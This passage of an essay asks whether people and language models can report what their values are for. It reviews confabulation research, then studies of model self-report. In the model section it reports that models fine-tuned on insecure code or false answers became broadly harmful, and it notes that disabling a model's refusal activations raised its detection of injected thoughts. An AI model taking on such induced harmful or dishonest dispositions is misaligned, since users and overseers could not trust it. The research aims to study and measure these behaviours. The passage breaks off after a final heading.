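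Rieznik and colleagues found that online participants reported less confidence in switched answers than in their own, even when they declined the chance to change them. They may have sensed that something was wrong without being able to say what, or they may have noticed the switch and not bothered to correct it.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tested whether better questions would help people explain their choices. They repeated the original choice-blindness experiment, in which people pick the more attractive of two faces and the experimenter sometimes secretly hands them the other photograph before asking them to explain the choice. People missed about 80% of the switches in the original experiment, and participants in the repeat did much the same when the experimenter simply asked why they had chosen the face. On one switched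 trial, however, each participant received the photograph face down and went through a guided interview before turning it over. After the interview, they caught the switch in 80% of cases.

The interviewer asked people what they had been seeing, hearing and feeling at the moment they began to choose. When they started justifying the choice or generalising about their tastes, she led them back to that moment. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it through particular mental acts, which the interview prompts.

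The improvement is striking, but it may be in memory rather than introspection. A person who has just recalled a face in detail can more easily notice that the photograph shows someone else, even if she doesn't know why she preferred the original. Catching the switch therefore does not prove that her account of the decision was accurate. The method is also hard to apply to a value, because there is no single moment of choice to recall. The nearest equivalent would be to ask the thrifty woman what she felt, and whom she was thinking of, when she put the coat back on the rail last Tuesday. Her answer would at least be about a particular event, and several such answers might show a pattern that she had never put into words.

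### Principles that people follow but cannot state

Hall and colleagues connected their moral survey with Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, in which people usually reach a moral judgment by quick intuition and construct reasons afterwards. The best-known support for the model comes from interviews that Haidt, Björklund and Murphy described in an unpublished manuscript, *Moral Dumbfounding* (2000). In one story used in the interviews, a brother and sister have sex on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, tell nobody and never do it again. Most people called this wrong. When they mentioned inbreeding or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story had excluded both. Many then ran out of reasons without changing their minds, and said that they couldn't explain it but knew it was wrong. Haidt called this state moral dumbfounding.

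In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) doubted that these people had no reasons. Many readers did not believe the story's assurance that nobody would come to harm, so harm was still a reason for them. Others thought incest breaks a moral rule, which is also a reason, even if it does not satisfy an interviewer who wants to hear about harm. Once Royzman and colleagues allowed for both, they found hardly anyone who was truly dumbfounded.

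That is a good reply to the claim that people condemn the siblings for no reason they can name, but it is less informative about what caused the condemnation. A reader who insists that the siblings will suffer may have condemned them for that reason, or her condemnation may have led her to expect suffering, and she would give the same explanation in either case. The results of the moral survey also pose a problem for Haidt. Hall and colleagues remark that if moral opinions came from strong gut feelings, a reversed answer should have felt wrong as soon as people read it out.

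Interviews like these have no independent record of what drives the judgment. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, created one by writing pairs of stories that differed in a single respect, so that a difference in a person's two judgments would reveal the principle behind it. They studied three principles:

- harm that someone causes by acting is worse than equal harm that he allows by doing nothing
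- harm that someone uses as a means to a goal is worse than equal harm that he foresees as a side effect
- harm that involves touching the victim is worse than equal harm that does not

On the whole, people's judgments followed all three distinctions. Participants who had judged a pair of stories differently were then asked to justify the difference. About 80% did so adequately when the stories differed in action, and about 60% when they differed in physical contact. When the stories differed in whether the death was a means or a side effect, only about a third gave an adequate justification, and the rest could not identify the feature that distinguished the killing they had judged worse.

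This is much better evidence than a failure to satisfy an interviewer, because Cushman and colleagues knew which feature differed between the scenarios. The same people could usually state one principle and usually not another, so there is no single answer to whether people understand their own moral judgments, and someone who can articulate one value may not be able to articulate another. The study tested only whether people could state a distinction, not whether they could explain what it did for them or why they came to draw it.

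### Asking about functions directly

In *Selected Publications on Attitude Functions*, Herek describes two ways of measuring what an attitude does for the person who holds it, both from 1987. In the first, he analysed the themes in 110 students' essays about their attitudes towards lesbians and gay men and found patterns that indicated three functions. Some attitudes seemed to organise the student's past experience with gay people, some seemed to defend the student against inner conflict, and others expressed who the student was. These classifications correlated with other measures of the students as he had predicted.

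A reader can infer a value's function from what the writer of an essay dwells on, even if the essay never states it. For example, a man may refer to his friends in every paragraph without ever mentioning that he wants their approval. But readers need a good theory of what each theme indicates, and they bring their own biases to it. Reading essays also takes a long time.

The second method was the Attitude Functions Inventory, a short, ten-item questionnaire about what a person's attitude is based on. Herek used it to study attitudes towards gay people and towards people with AIDS, mental illness or cancer. It divides the expressive function in two, so that an attitude can express either the person's values or ties to other people. The items for each function were supposed to measure the same thing, but how well they agreed varied, with reliability coefficients from 0.41 (poor) to 0.82 (good),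 where 1 would be perfect.

With the inventory, unlike the essays, the respondent himself has to judge what his attitude is based on. He can tick a box even if he doesn't know, so a score by itself shows only what he believes about his attitude, or what he is willing to admit.

If the scores pick out real functions, people with different scores should respond to different things. In a telephone survey of 382 American adults, published in 1998, Herek and John Capitanio used the inventory to divide heterosexual respondents into two groups. The first group's attitudes about AIDS seemed to be about the risk of infection, while the second group's seemed to express personal values. In the second group, but not the first, people's feelings about gay men were the main predictor of whether they supported punitive AIDS policies and of how they felt about someone who had caught the disease through gay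 sex.

This is some of the best evidence that people can report a function, since respondents' answers about the basis of their attitudes predicted how those attitudes related to their other beliefs. It has two weaknesses. First, all the data came from what people told an interviewer, so a man who thinks of himself as principled could have answered every question to match. Second, the groups differed only on some matters. In both groups, whether people intended to avoid someone with AIDS depended mainly on their beliefs about contagion. Herek calls this functional consensus, and it means that a respondent, like the party guest, could have given the right explanation just by knowing why most people avoid an infection, without knowing their own reasons.

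The inventory is least convincing on the defensive function. In Herek's invented example, Mr. Adams's opposition to a home for people with AIDS can protect him from anxiety about his sexuality only as long as he is unaware that it does so. He could truthfully report that the subject makes him uncomfortable, and a psychologist could take that as a clue. But if he could tick a box marked "this spares me from thinking about myself", the attitude would already have stopped protecting him.

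## Why might the function of a value be harder to report than its content?

When the thrifty woman walks home in the rain instead of taking a taxi, she can tell that she dislikes the fare, and roughly how wet she would get to avoid it. Her dislike is present while she decides. What her thrift is for may be nowhere in her mind at that moment, because it may depend on what happened to her years ago, or on how her sisters treat people who waste money. This suggests an argument for expecting people to report functions less accurately than content and weight:

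1. The content and weight of a value are features of a person's present state.
2. The function of a value depends on its history, or on its effects across many situations.
3. Introspection reveals, at most, a person's present state.
4. So introspection could be accurate about content and weight and still miss function.

An exact double of the woman, formed by accident this morning like the one in Millikan's example, would show how much the second step matters. The double would dislike the taxi fare as much as she does, describe that dislike equally well, and give the same account of what its thrift was for. But its thrift would have no history, so on a historical definition it would have no function. If two identical minds can differ in this way, nobody can discover a value's function by examining the mind alone.

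For functions in Cummins's sense, the missing facts are about her surroundings. Her thrift keeps her close to her family only because they are frugal. If they all became big spenders while she was abroad, her thrift would stop having this effect before anything changed in her.

In *The Function of Reason*, Sperber (2017) describes his anthropological fieldwork in southern Ethiopia, where he kept asking people what the symbols in their rituals meant and why they performed the rituals as they did. They always answered that their fathers and forefathers had done it that way. He looked for a wise elder who knew more, never found one, and began to wonder if the answer was correct. He came to think that people performed the rituals because of precedent and that the symbols had no hidden meaning. He proposed that their function was to direct everyone's attention the same way, which gave people common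 interests and values. The people he questioned may have been right about why they performed the rituals, but none of them mentioned this effect. Any one participant would find it hard to notice, since it occurs across a whole group over many years. The effect is Sperber's theory, not an established fact, so his story illustrates the argument but doesn't prove it.

### What memory and deliberate choice can add

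People can learn what a value is for without introspection. A thrifty woman has seen more of her own life than any observer has, and she may remember a winter of cold rooms when she was six. But she can remember that winter without knowing what it caused. Her brother lived through it too and spends freely, so the cold rooms alone don't explain her thrift.

Attitudes can also outlast the memories that produced them. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, points out that people often know they liked a restaurant or distrusted a colleague long after forgetting the details. Sometimes they never knew the reason, because they weren't paying attention when they formed the attitude.

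Recent memories are more useful, since what sustains a value now matters more than what started it. The woman may have noticed that she sleeps badly whenever her savings drop. That is evidence about an effect across many situations, and she has more of it than her accountant does. She still has to infer the value's function, but she can do so partly from feelings that only she has had.

People who adopt a value on purpose are in the best position to know its function. Suppose a man resolves to live frugally until he has paid his debts. His intention is a state of mind he can report, and it is also why he is frugal. Keeling (2021), in *Knowing our Reasons*, argues that people at least sometimes learn why they hold an attitude in a distinctive first-personal way, and this man is a plausible example. But few people become loyal or honest by making a resolution. The frugal man's knowledge can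 also go out of date. Ten years after the last payment, he may be frugal because he enjoys feeling in control, but still say he is being careful about debt.

The argument therefore allows that people can sometimes know what a value is for. It gives the most reason for doubt about values that people picked up without a plan, and about effects that show up mainly in other people's behaviour.

### Why people don't say that they don't know

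In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) argues that people who don't know what a value is for rarely admit it because they are unaware of their ignorance. On her view, people who confabulate about a choice or an attitude know what they chose or think, but lack information about how they came to choose or think it. They may have no access to that information, have a motive for rejecting it, or dismiss the true explanation as implausible. Someone might have heard, for instance, that people copy their parents' spending habits, and consider this too simple to explain their own.

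Three theories explain why people then give the wrong answers they do. Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive…*, argues that people work out their own attitudes with the same mental faculty they use to work out other people's. This faculty can't observe beliefs or desires directly, so it interprets what a person says and does and, in her own case, the words and images that pass through her mind. Carruthers suggests that this doesn't feel like interpretation because the faculty has a built-in rule that a person who thinks she is in a mental state is in it.

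As evidence, Carruthers cites experiments in which students write an essay against their own opinion, such as one in favour of higher tuition fees. Students who believe they chose freely to write it feel bad and afterwards report less opposition to higher fees. Those who think they had little choice don't change their answers, although their essays are just as good. If the experimenter first asks how important the issue is, the students who felt free play down its importance and go on opposing the increase. Either answer makes them feel better. Carruthers argues that if the students were aware of their real opinions, they would know they were lying and feel worse. One commentator on his essay replied that such mistakes show that self-knowledge is fallible, but not that it is as unreliable as our knowledge of other people.

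Carruthers's theory covers content as well as function, but people usually have more evidence about content. The woman may think "what a waste" several times a day and never think "this will please my mother". If Carruthers is right, people should report a function correctly when common sense suggests it, and miss it when common sense doesn't or when it leaves little trace in their thoughts and behaviour, whether or not the mistake flatters them.

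Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Précis of The Enigma of Reason*, start instead from what people use reasons for. People need others to cooperate with them, so they give reasons to show that they are reliable and to persuade listeners who don't fully trust them. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to favour their own side and to start with fairly banal reasons, since they can find better ones if a listener objects. Sperber argues that listeners who gained nothing from arguments would stop paying attention to them, so he rejects the cynical view that reasoning evolved for manipulating others. Some philosophers conclude that people who confabulate are mainly defending their attitudes, and only secondarily explaining where those attitudes came from.

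Robin Hanson and Kevin Simler make the related claim, in a book on ten areas of life, that people's real motives differ from their stated ones. In *Mysterious Motivation*, a post about the book on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that people use medicine more to show concern for each other than to improve their health, though they think health is their main reason for choosing treatments. He suggests that people care little about the gap in general, and notice it mainly when someone could accuse them of breaking a norm. The post's evidence is mostly everyday observation, such as people listing requirements for a partner and then falling for someone who meets few of them, which fits his theory but could also be explained by simple ignorance.

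If explanations serve to justify the speaker, people should misreport functions that would embarrass them in front of those whose opinion matters to them. For example, a woman might say she saves so that she'll never be a burden, because that sounds more respectable than saving so that her mother will prefer her to her brother. If her thrift really does keep her from being a burden, she has reported its function correctly, but she might have given the same answer if it didn't.

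Third, some functions may work only while people are unaware of them. The students' relief is an example, if Carruthers has explained it correctly, and so is the protection from anxiety that Herek imagined for Mr. Adams. If the woman's thrift lets her feel superior to her brother, she may need to believe that she is only being sensible, because admitting to herself that she saved in order to look down on him might make her feel petty instead. Cushman mentions a social version, in which people deceive themselves because sincere believers are more convincing.

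Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, distinguishes filling a gap in one's self-knowledge from avoiding an unwelcome truth, though she thinks people often do both at once. People can accept any explanation that makes sense if they only want to fill a gap, but not if they are protecting their self-esteem. In the second case, their mistakes should mostly be about functions that would shame or frighten them. They are also likely to resist the right answer when they hear it, and if they accept it, they may hold the value less strongly.

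One way to compare the theories would be to ask the woman about a cousin who is thrifty for the same reason. If she interprets herself as she would anyone else, she should make similar mistakes about both. But if she is justifying herself or protecting her self-esteem, she may see clearly that the cousin saves to feel superior. Her denial that she does the same wouldn't show whether she does, because she would deny it whether or not it was true.

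### Knowing the reason but not its cause

In *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons* (2015), Sandis argues that psychologists sometimes accuse people of confabulating when those people have answered correctly. He distinguishes the considerations people act on from the causes that lead them to treat those considerations as reasons. His fictional Professor Moody believes he grades essays purely on merit, but his moods affect what he sees in them. In one mood he finds a reference to the singer Julio Iglesias pedestrian, and in another he might have found it imaginative. Sandis also describes Frank, who hires Arno instead of Maureen because he thinks Arno types faster. Frank is wrong, and his mistake comes from a bias against women that he doesn't know he has. But typing speed is the consideration he acted on, so he is correct when he gives it as his reason.

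Sandis's distinction explains how someone can answer truthfully and still leave out the function of a value. "It would be a waste of money" may be exactly what the woman is thinking when she refuses the taxi. The need that makes waste matter so much to her is a cause of her having that reason. Sandis says that when people act, they are typically ignorant of their "motives, needs, drives, and associations". So he defends people's reports of what their values favour, but largely concedes that they can't report what those values are for. The man in debt is an exception, because his reason for saving is that it will clear his debts, which is also what his frugality is for.

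Even people's reports of the considerations they acted on may be less reliable than Sandis suggests. Bortolotti imagines two shoppers who choose the right-hand pair from a row of identical stockings and explain that it was the brightest. Sylvia did see it as the brightest when she chose it. Roberto chose it because of its position and thought of brightness only when someone asked him why. Sandis's defence works for Sylvia but not for Roberto, even though both give the same answer.

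Sandis also suggests that the shoppers in the original experiment might have answered differently if they had been asked explicitly about underlying causes. Wording the question that way might also stop the thrifty woman from defending thrift instead of explaining it, but it wouldn't give her information she doesn't have.

### A false history with a usable purpose

Cushman defends even explanations that misstate people's reasons for acting. In his account of rationalization, a person acts, then constructs beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, and then adopts them. He calls the result a "useful fiction".

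He thinks it is useful because instincts, habits and social norms influence much of what people do and tend to produce behaviour that works. Natural selection has shaped instincts, rewards have shaped habits, and cultural evolution has shaped norms. People's behaviour can therefore contain information that their conscious beliefs lack. They can extract some of it by asking what they would have had to believe or want to act as they did.

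Suppose a woman who knows nothing about snakes instinctively jumps back from one. She could conclude that snakes are dangerous, although no such belief made her jump. She could also conclude that snakes shoot crossbows, which would explain the jump just as well. To rule that out, she has to consider how plausible each belief was beforehand. Cushman compares this to Bayes' rule, which for this case says

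*P*(belief | action) ∝ *P*(action | belief) × *P*(belief)

The left side is the probability of the belief given the action, and ∝ means "is proportional to". For the crossbow theory, the first term on the right is high, because anyone with that belief would jump. But the second is very low, because animals can't use crossbows. Cushman claims only that rationalization approximates this calculation, not that people actually do it.

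His example from Fiji is closer to a value. A taboo there stops pregnant and nursing women from eating certain seafood, most of which contains toxins that are especially risky for fetuses and infants. Most mothers follow the taboo because it is the norm, without knowing exactly what the risks are. A mother who said she avoided the seafood because it was dangerous would be wrong about her motive. But she would be right that most of it was dangerous, and she might sensibly keep it away from her baby and from sick people. If the taboo survived because it protected infants, she would also have identified its function.

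Suppose thrift spread through poor farming families because it got them through bad harvests, and a woman from one of these families absorbed it from her parents without thinking about harvests. If she now says she is thrifty to protect herself from poverty, she is wrong about how she became thrifty, though she has correctly identified why the custom lasted.

However, a custom may have survived for one reason while a particular person keeps to it for another. Cushman judges usefulness by biological fitness, on average and over time, not by whether a custom meets a particular woman's needs. His method also favours familiar explanations, and protection from poverty is a more familiar purpose for thrift than a sister's approval. If her sister's approval sustains the woman's thrift, she may still infer that its purpose is protection from poverty.

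The experiments he cites also support only part of his theory. In one, researchers tricked people into thinking they had chosen one of two holiday destinations, and those people came to like it more. This shows that people adjust their desires to fit what they think they have done, but not that the new desires are usually better for them.

An invented purpose can also become a real one. Jefferson discusses an example from the philosopher Summers in which someone gives money to a beggar out of fear but explains it as helping a person in need. After saying so, the giver feels some pressure to help the next person too. Jefferson warns that the same pressure can make people behave worse if they excuse what they did by endorsing a bad principle. If the woman comes to want security because she said her thrift was for security, her answer will correctly describe one of her present aims, but she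 may still depend on her thrift for her family's approval.

### When a wrong explanation helps

Bortolotti argues that confabulation can benefit the person who does it. A plausible explanation helps people see themselves as competent and fairly consistent, which keeps them motivated to pursue their goals, including learning. She cites research in which graduates looking for work were more likely to get desirable offers if they played down the inconsistency of their preferences. An explanation also gives other people something to question, whereas "I don't know" can sound like "there was no reason" and end the conversation. She thinks this feedback helps people gain knowledge, but accepts that this benefit doesn't cancel the harm of believing a false explanation.

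How much a listener can help someone report a value's function depends on what the listener knows. Suppose the woman says that she saves in case she loses her job. A friend who knows that she has three years' wages in the bank can ask why she still winces at a restaurant bill. Mercier and Sperber expect people to judge other people's reasons more strictly than their own, so the friend may question an explanation that the woman accepts. But if her savings are small, the explanation will probably sound right to both of them, even if her thrift is really about her family.

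## Can a language model report the dispositions it has learned?

Researchers can give a language model a new preference, record exactly how strong it is, and then check how well the model describes it, which nobody can do with a person. They create the preference by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Each example slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, and if the examples all show the same preference, the model usually acquires it. Because the researchers chose the preference, they have a better record to check the model's self-report against than psychologists ever have for a person's.

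### Macbeth's taste in condos

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on risky choices and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although none of the examples said so. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested more detailed preferences that were much harder to guess. They assigned each of 100 characters one kind of decision. Macbeth bought condos, for example, and Thor bought refrigerators. A character's options differed in the same five attributes each time, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. The researchers drew a weight for each attribute at random from −100 to +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 of each character's choices, without mentioning the weights.

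After this training, the models made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers estimated the weights behind those choices, much as Morris and colleagues did for people choosing homes. The estimated weights correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the random weights, so the models had learned the preferences well. In separate conversations, where a model couldn't look back at its choices, the researchers asked how heavily it was weighing each attribute. They also asked the original models, which hadn't been trained on the preferences.

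In a second round of fine-tuning, the researchers showed the models correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They then tested the models on 100 new characters without training in any preferences for them, so the models had to rely on their own idea of, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The table gives the correlations between the weights the models reported and the weights behind their choices.

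| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in preferences: original model's guesses | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained-in preferences: after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained-in preferences: after training on reports too | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters: before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters: after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row rules out common sense as the explanation for the result in the second. The last two rows are the most encouraging, because practice at reporting some preferences made the models better at reporting others. Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models came close to the correlation of about 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people. The comparison is rough, because one study pooled the attributes of all the characters and the other averaged a separate correlation for each person.

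Macbeth's preferences came from a random number generator and met no need of his, so they had no purpose for a model to report. The experiment shows that models can report the content and weight of a preference, but it could not test whether they can report what a preference is for.

### Closer to a value

A liking for low ceilings is also very different from a value such as honesty. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) studied broader dispositions. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either false answers to trivia questions or insecure code. Such training can make a model harmful in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They then partly reversed the effect by fine-tuning the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they scored the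 models' harmfulness and asked them whether they were harmless or harmful, honest or dishonest, and so on.

Across 15 versions of the models, harmfulness and self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models trained on insecure code averaged 0.39 for harmfulness and rated themselves 0.36. After the corrective training, the figures were 0.24 and 0.23. The trivia models rated themselves less accurately. Their harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43, but their self-ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14, which overstated their improvement. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, which counted only the worst of ten answers to each prompt.

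A model trained to give false answers might also call itself harmful only because that answer was false before the training. This could explain some of the trivia models' self-ratings, but it less easily explains the self-ratings of the models trained on code. The study is therefore decent evidence that models can report the direction of a broad disposition, and sometimes its strength. The researchers did not ask the models what being harmful did for them.

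### Knowing oneself better than others do

The evidence so far shows that models can report their dispositions accurately, but as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, they could do this without introspection. Training on Macbeth's choices might have taught a model separately to choose low ceilings for him and to say that he likes them. Its report would then match its choices without being based on whatever produces them.

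Some evidence suggests that models learn this way. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model to give randomly chosen words as the first or second word of its answers to 500 questions. The model also became better at predicting those words, although nobody had trained it to make predictions.

An older approach tests for privileged access by comparing a model's predictions about itself with an observer's. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour and found that each did so better than another model trained on the same behaviour. Naphade and colleagues found a similar advantage without fine-tuning the models for the task. Their tests included naming the fifth word of an answer the model had not yet written and predicting which side it would take in an ethical dilemma after thinking it through. On average,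 models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

That is privileged access to what a model will do, but not necessarily to why. Binder and colleagues acknowledged that a model can predict its answer by silently working it out and reporting some feature of it. Similarly, a woman can imagine the fare and predict that she'll refuse a taxi without learning what her thrift is for.

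### Choices first, reports later

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) asked whether a model's report comes from the preference it describes. They reserve the word "introspection" for reports that are both faithful and grounded. They repeated the experiment with invented characters on Qwen3, a family of models whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that they could add or remove, instead of changing the whole model.

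The researchers saved copies of the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, during training. At checkpoint 1000, the model was acting on preferences that it could hardly describe. Its choices correlated 0.82 with the preferences they were teaching it, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with its choices. By checkpoint 3000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The reports had improved much more than the choices, although all the training was on choices.

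Models of all sizes learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9, but only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. Before the training, every model except the smallest had reported its preferences somewhat faithfully, probably because its choices and reports both followed common sense. Training on random preferences broke that link. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative correlations between their reports and choices, so they tended to report the opposite of what they did, and Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain this.

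The delay does not always occur. Of the two Gemma 4 models from Google, only the larger learned to report its preferences faithfully, and only in some training runs. In those runs its reports improved along with its choices. The Qwen model's reports were also fairly faithful throughout training when it could reason in writing before answering, though the researchers tested this in only one run. Perhaps it considered how it would choose in a few cases and inferred its preferences from those choices, as Carruthers thinks people do.

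Atkinson and colleagues looked at where the model stored the preferences to find out what had changed between the two checkpoints. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each passing its results to the next. The researchers removed the adapter from more and more layers and watched the model's choices and reports change. The changes came five or six layers earlier in the faithful checkpoint than in the unfaithful one, which suggests that the preferences had moved towards the start of the stack. A model may already have machinery for putting preferences into words, and that machinery can use only what earlier layers supply.

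They tested this idea on a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers. When they trained every layer, the model reported its preferences poorly. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, it still learned to choose well and reported much better. To check whether this was just because they had trained fewer parameters, they froze the early layers and trained the later ones instead. The reports were then either unrelated to the choices or opposed to them. If this explanation is right, a model could report one of two equally strong preferences better than the other because of where training happened to store them.

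### A test for grounding

Atkinson and colleagues then tested for grounding directly. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, with one adapter in each pair built on the early checkpoint and the other on the late one. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character's preferences from the same examples. All 64 resulting models chose well, but only those built on the late checkpoint reported accurately.

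For each model, the researchers estimated how much every part of the adapter contributed to making choices, and then how much it contributed to reporting. This gave two long lists of scores, **d** for decisions and **r** for reports, which they compared by

similarity = (**d** · **r**) / (‖**d**‖ ‖**r**‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of each part's two scores. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the lists' overall size. The result is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and about 0 if the two patterns are unrelated.

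The faithful models averaged 0.34 and the unfaithful ones 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.16 to 0.36. Reporting relied most heavily on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also relied most heavily on layer 38 in the faithful models, but on layer 49 in the unfaithful ones. The researchers checked these estimates by switching on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

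This is good evidence that a model's choices and its accurate reports can have a common cause. It is also practical, because one can calculate the similarity without knowing whether a report is true, or even understanding it.

But the test cannot yet certify any single model, because the two groups' scores overlapped. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", one whose accurate reports come from some unrelated mechanism. All the faithful models were built on the late checkpoint, so some other difference between the checkpoints could explain the gap. When the researchers compared 100 characters within the early checkpoint, similarity was only weakly related to faithfulness, with a correlation of 0.20 and a confidence interval that nearly reached zero.

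Training a model to give better reports may not make those reports better grounded. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), researchers trained models to report signals inside their own networks, such as the activity of a neuron. The reports matched the signals' natural variation but mostly failed to track changes the researchers made directly. The models had apparently learned to report something that usually accompanied the signal. Including such changes in the training largely solved the problem. Plunkett and colleagues' second round of fine-tuning used only examples of correct reports, so the increase from 0.54 to 0.74 might reflect greater faithfulness without much improvement in grounding.

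### Injected thoughts

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, also changed a model's internal state directly and asked the model about it. As a model processes text, its layers produce patterns of numbers called activations. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded the model's activations when he asked about bread and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into it, added the pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

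Lindsey set four criteria for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate and grounded. It must also be internal, so a model does not qualify if it infers its state by reading what it has already written. The model must also register that it is in the state before describing it. Injecting "bread" might simply push a model to say "bread", but that alone would not lead it to say that it had noticed an unexpected thought.

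At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept on about 20% of trials, and it raised no false alarms on 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. But it often failed in odd ways. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean was calm. Lindsey also warns that the model may have made up the details when it described how a thought felt.

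*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that evidence of this sort does not establish introspection in a strong sense, for which it sets two conditions. One is privileged access, by which it means that a model could not have produced the report from its input alone. The other is second-order computation, in which the model forms a representation of its own state, such as "my answer was a guess", and bases the report on it.

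Some earlier studies fail the first condition. Researchers sorted texts into groups according to the activations each text produced in a model, and treated the model's success at predicting the groups as introspection. Singh and colleagues showed that simple classifiers, which saw only the words and none of the model's later processing, predicted the groups as well as the model or better. When they changed the labels so that the labels no longer followed the meaning of the texts, the model did barely better than if it had always given the most common answer.

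Concept injection meets the first condition, because the text is the same with or without an injection. However, a model can pass the test just by noticing that something is odd. To test for this, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both passed a version of the original test, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injected thought. Singh and colleagues conclude that passing Lindsey's test is not enough to show introspection, but they don't conclude that models lack it.

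The second condition, that the model form a representation of its own state, may be stricter than necessary for someone who wants to know a model's values, because an accurate and grounded report is useful either way. Singh and colleagues also accept that a system could monitor what is in its states without knowing where they came from. A person can know that she is anxious, for example, without knowing whether the cause is coffee or money worries. But the function of a value depends partly on what produced and sustains it, so not knowing where a state came from is a serious obstacle to identifying what a value is for.

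### Noticing without knowing what

Models often can't identify what they have detected, either. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two very large open models. Excluding garbled replies, Qwen3 235B detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Wrong guesses generally had little to do with the injected concept and tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things.

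Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. The model does detect that something has happened, but then makes up what it was. The evidence for detection calls for some caution, because injections also made Qwen claim to feel that it had hands 29% of the time in one setting. Qwen reported injected thoughts more often in that setting, so a general tendency to say yes does not fully explain those reports.

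*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, likewise found that detecting an injection and naming it depend on largely separate mechanisms. Detection appeared only after models were trained to prefer some answers to others. Models may also be able to detect more than they report. When the researchers disabled the part of Gemma 3 27B's activations that drives refusals, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. Chatbots often learn to deny having thoughts, so a model's claim that it noticed nothing may be a trained habit.

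Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, designed a task to answer the critics. The text stayed the same, and a model had to say at which of ten positions an injection had occurred, or answer "none". Three models from different families named the right position on 44% to 66% of injection trials, compared with 10% for guessing, though the researchers had first picked the concepts that each model located best. The researchers traced the answers to small groups of attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Some heads influenced whether the model reported an injection, and others influenced which position it named. When the researchers redirected the second group to a different position, the models tended to name that position instead.

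So these reports do depend on the internal change. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection rather than an alternative to it. They count it as introspective access if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into words.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues are more sceptical in the newest reply, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026). They gave the OLMo 3 32B model nine sentences, altered the activations for one, and asked which it was. They also trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time while the model was guessing. By the end of its basic training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. But the probe was right 37.2% of the time, better than chance, even on an untrained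 network with random parameters. Altering the activations evidently leaves a trace that is easy to detect, and a model could learn to report it without any general ability to examine itself.

Rubin and colleagues' early model and Atkinson and colleagues' early checkpoint both contained information that they could not yet report. Rubin and colleagues' later model had learned to locate a change without training on preferred answers, so locating a change and saying that one occurred may be different skills. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) includes in its measure sham trials with no injection, so that a model gets no credit for always saying yes.

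The two sides disagree more about what to call the results than about the results themselves. Some models can report some changes in their own activations, but unreliably and often without identifying the change. An injected concept is also a temporary state that a researcher adds mid-conversation, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether a model can access its lasting dispositions.

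### Sixteen habits and no objective

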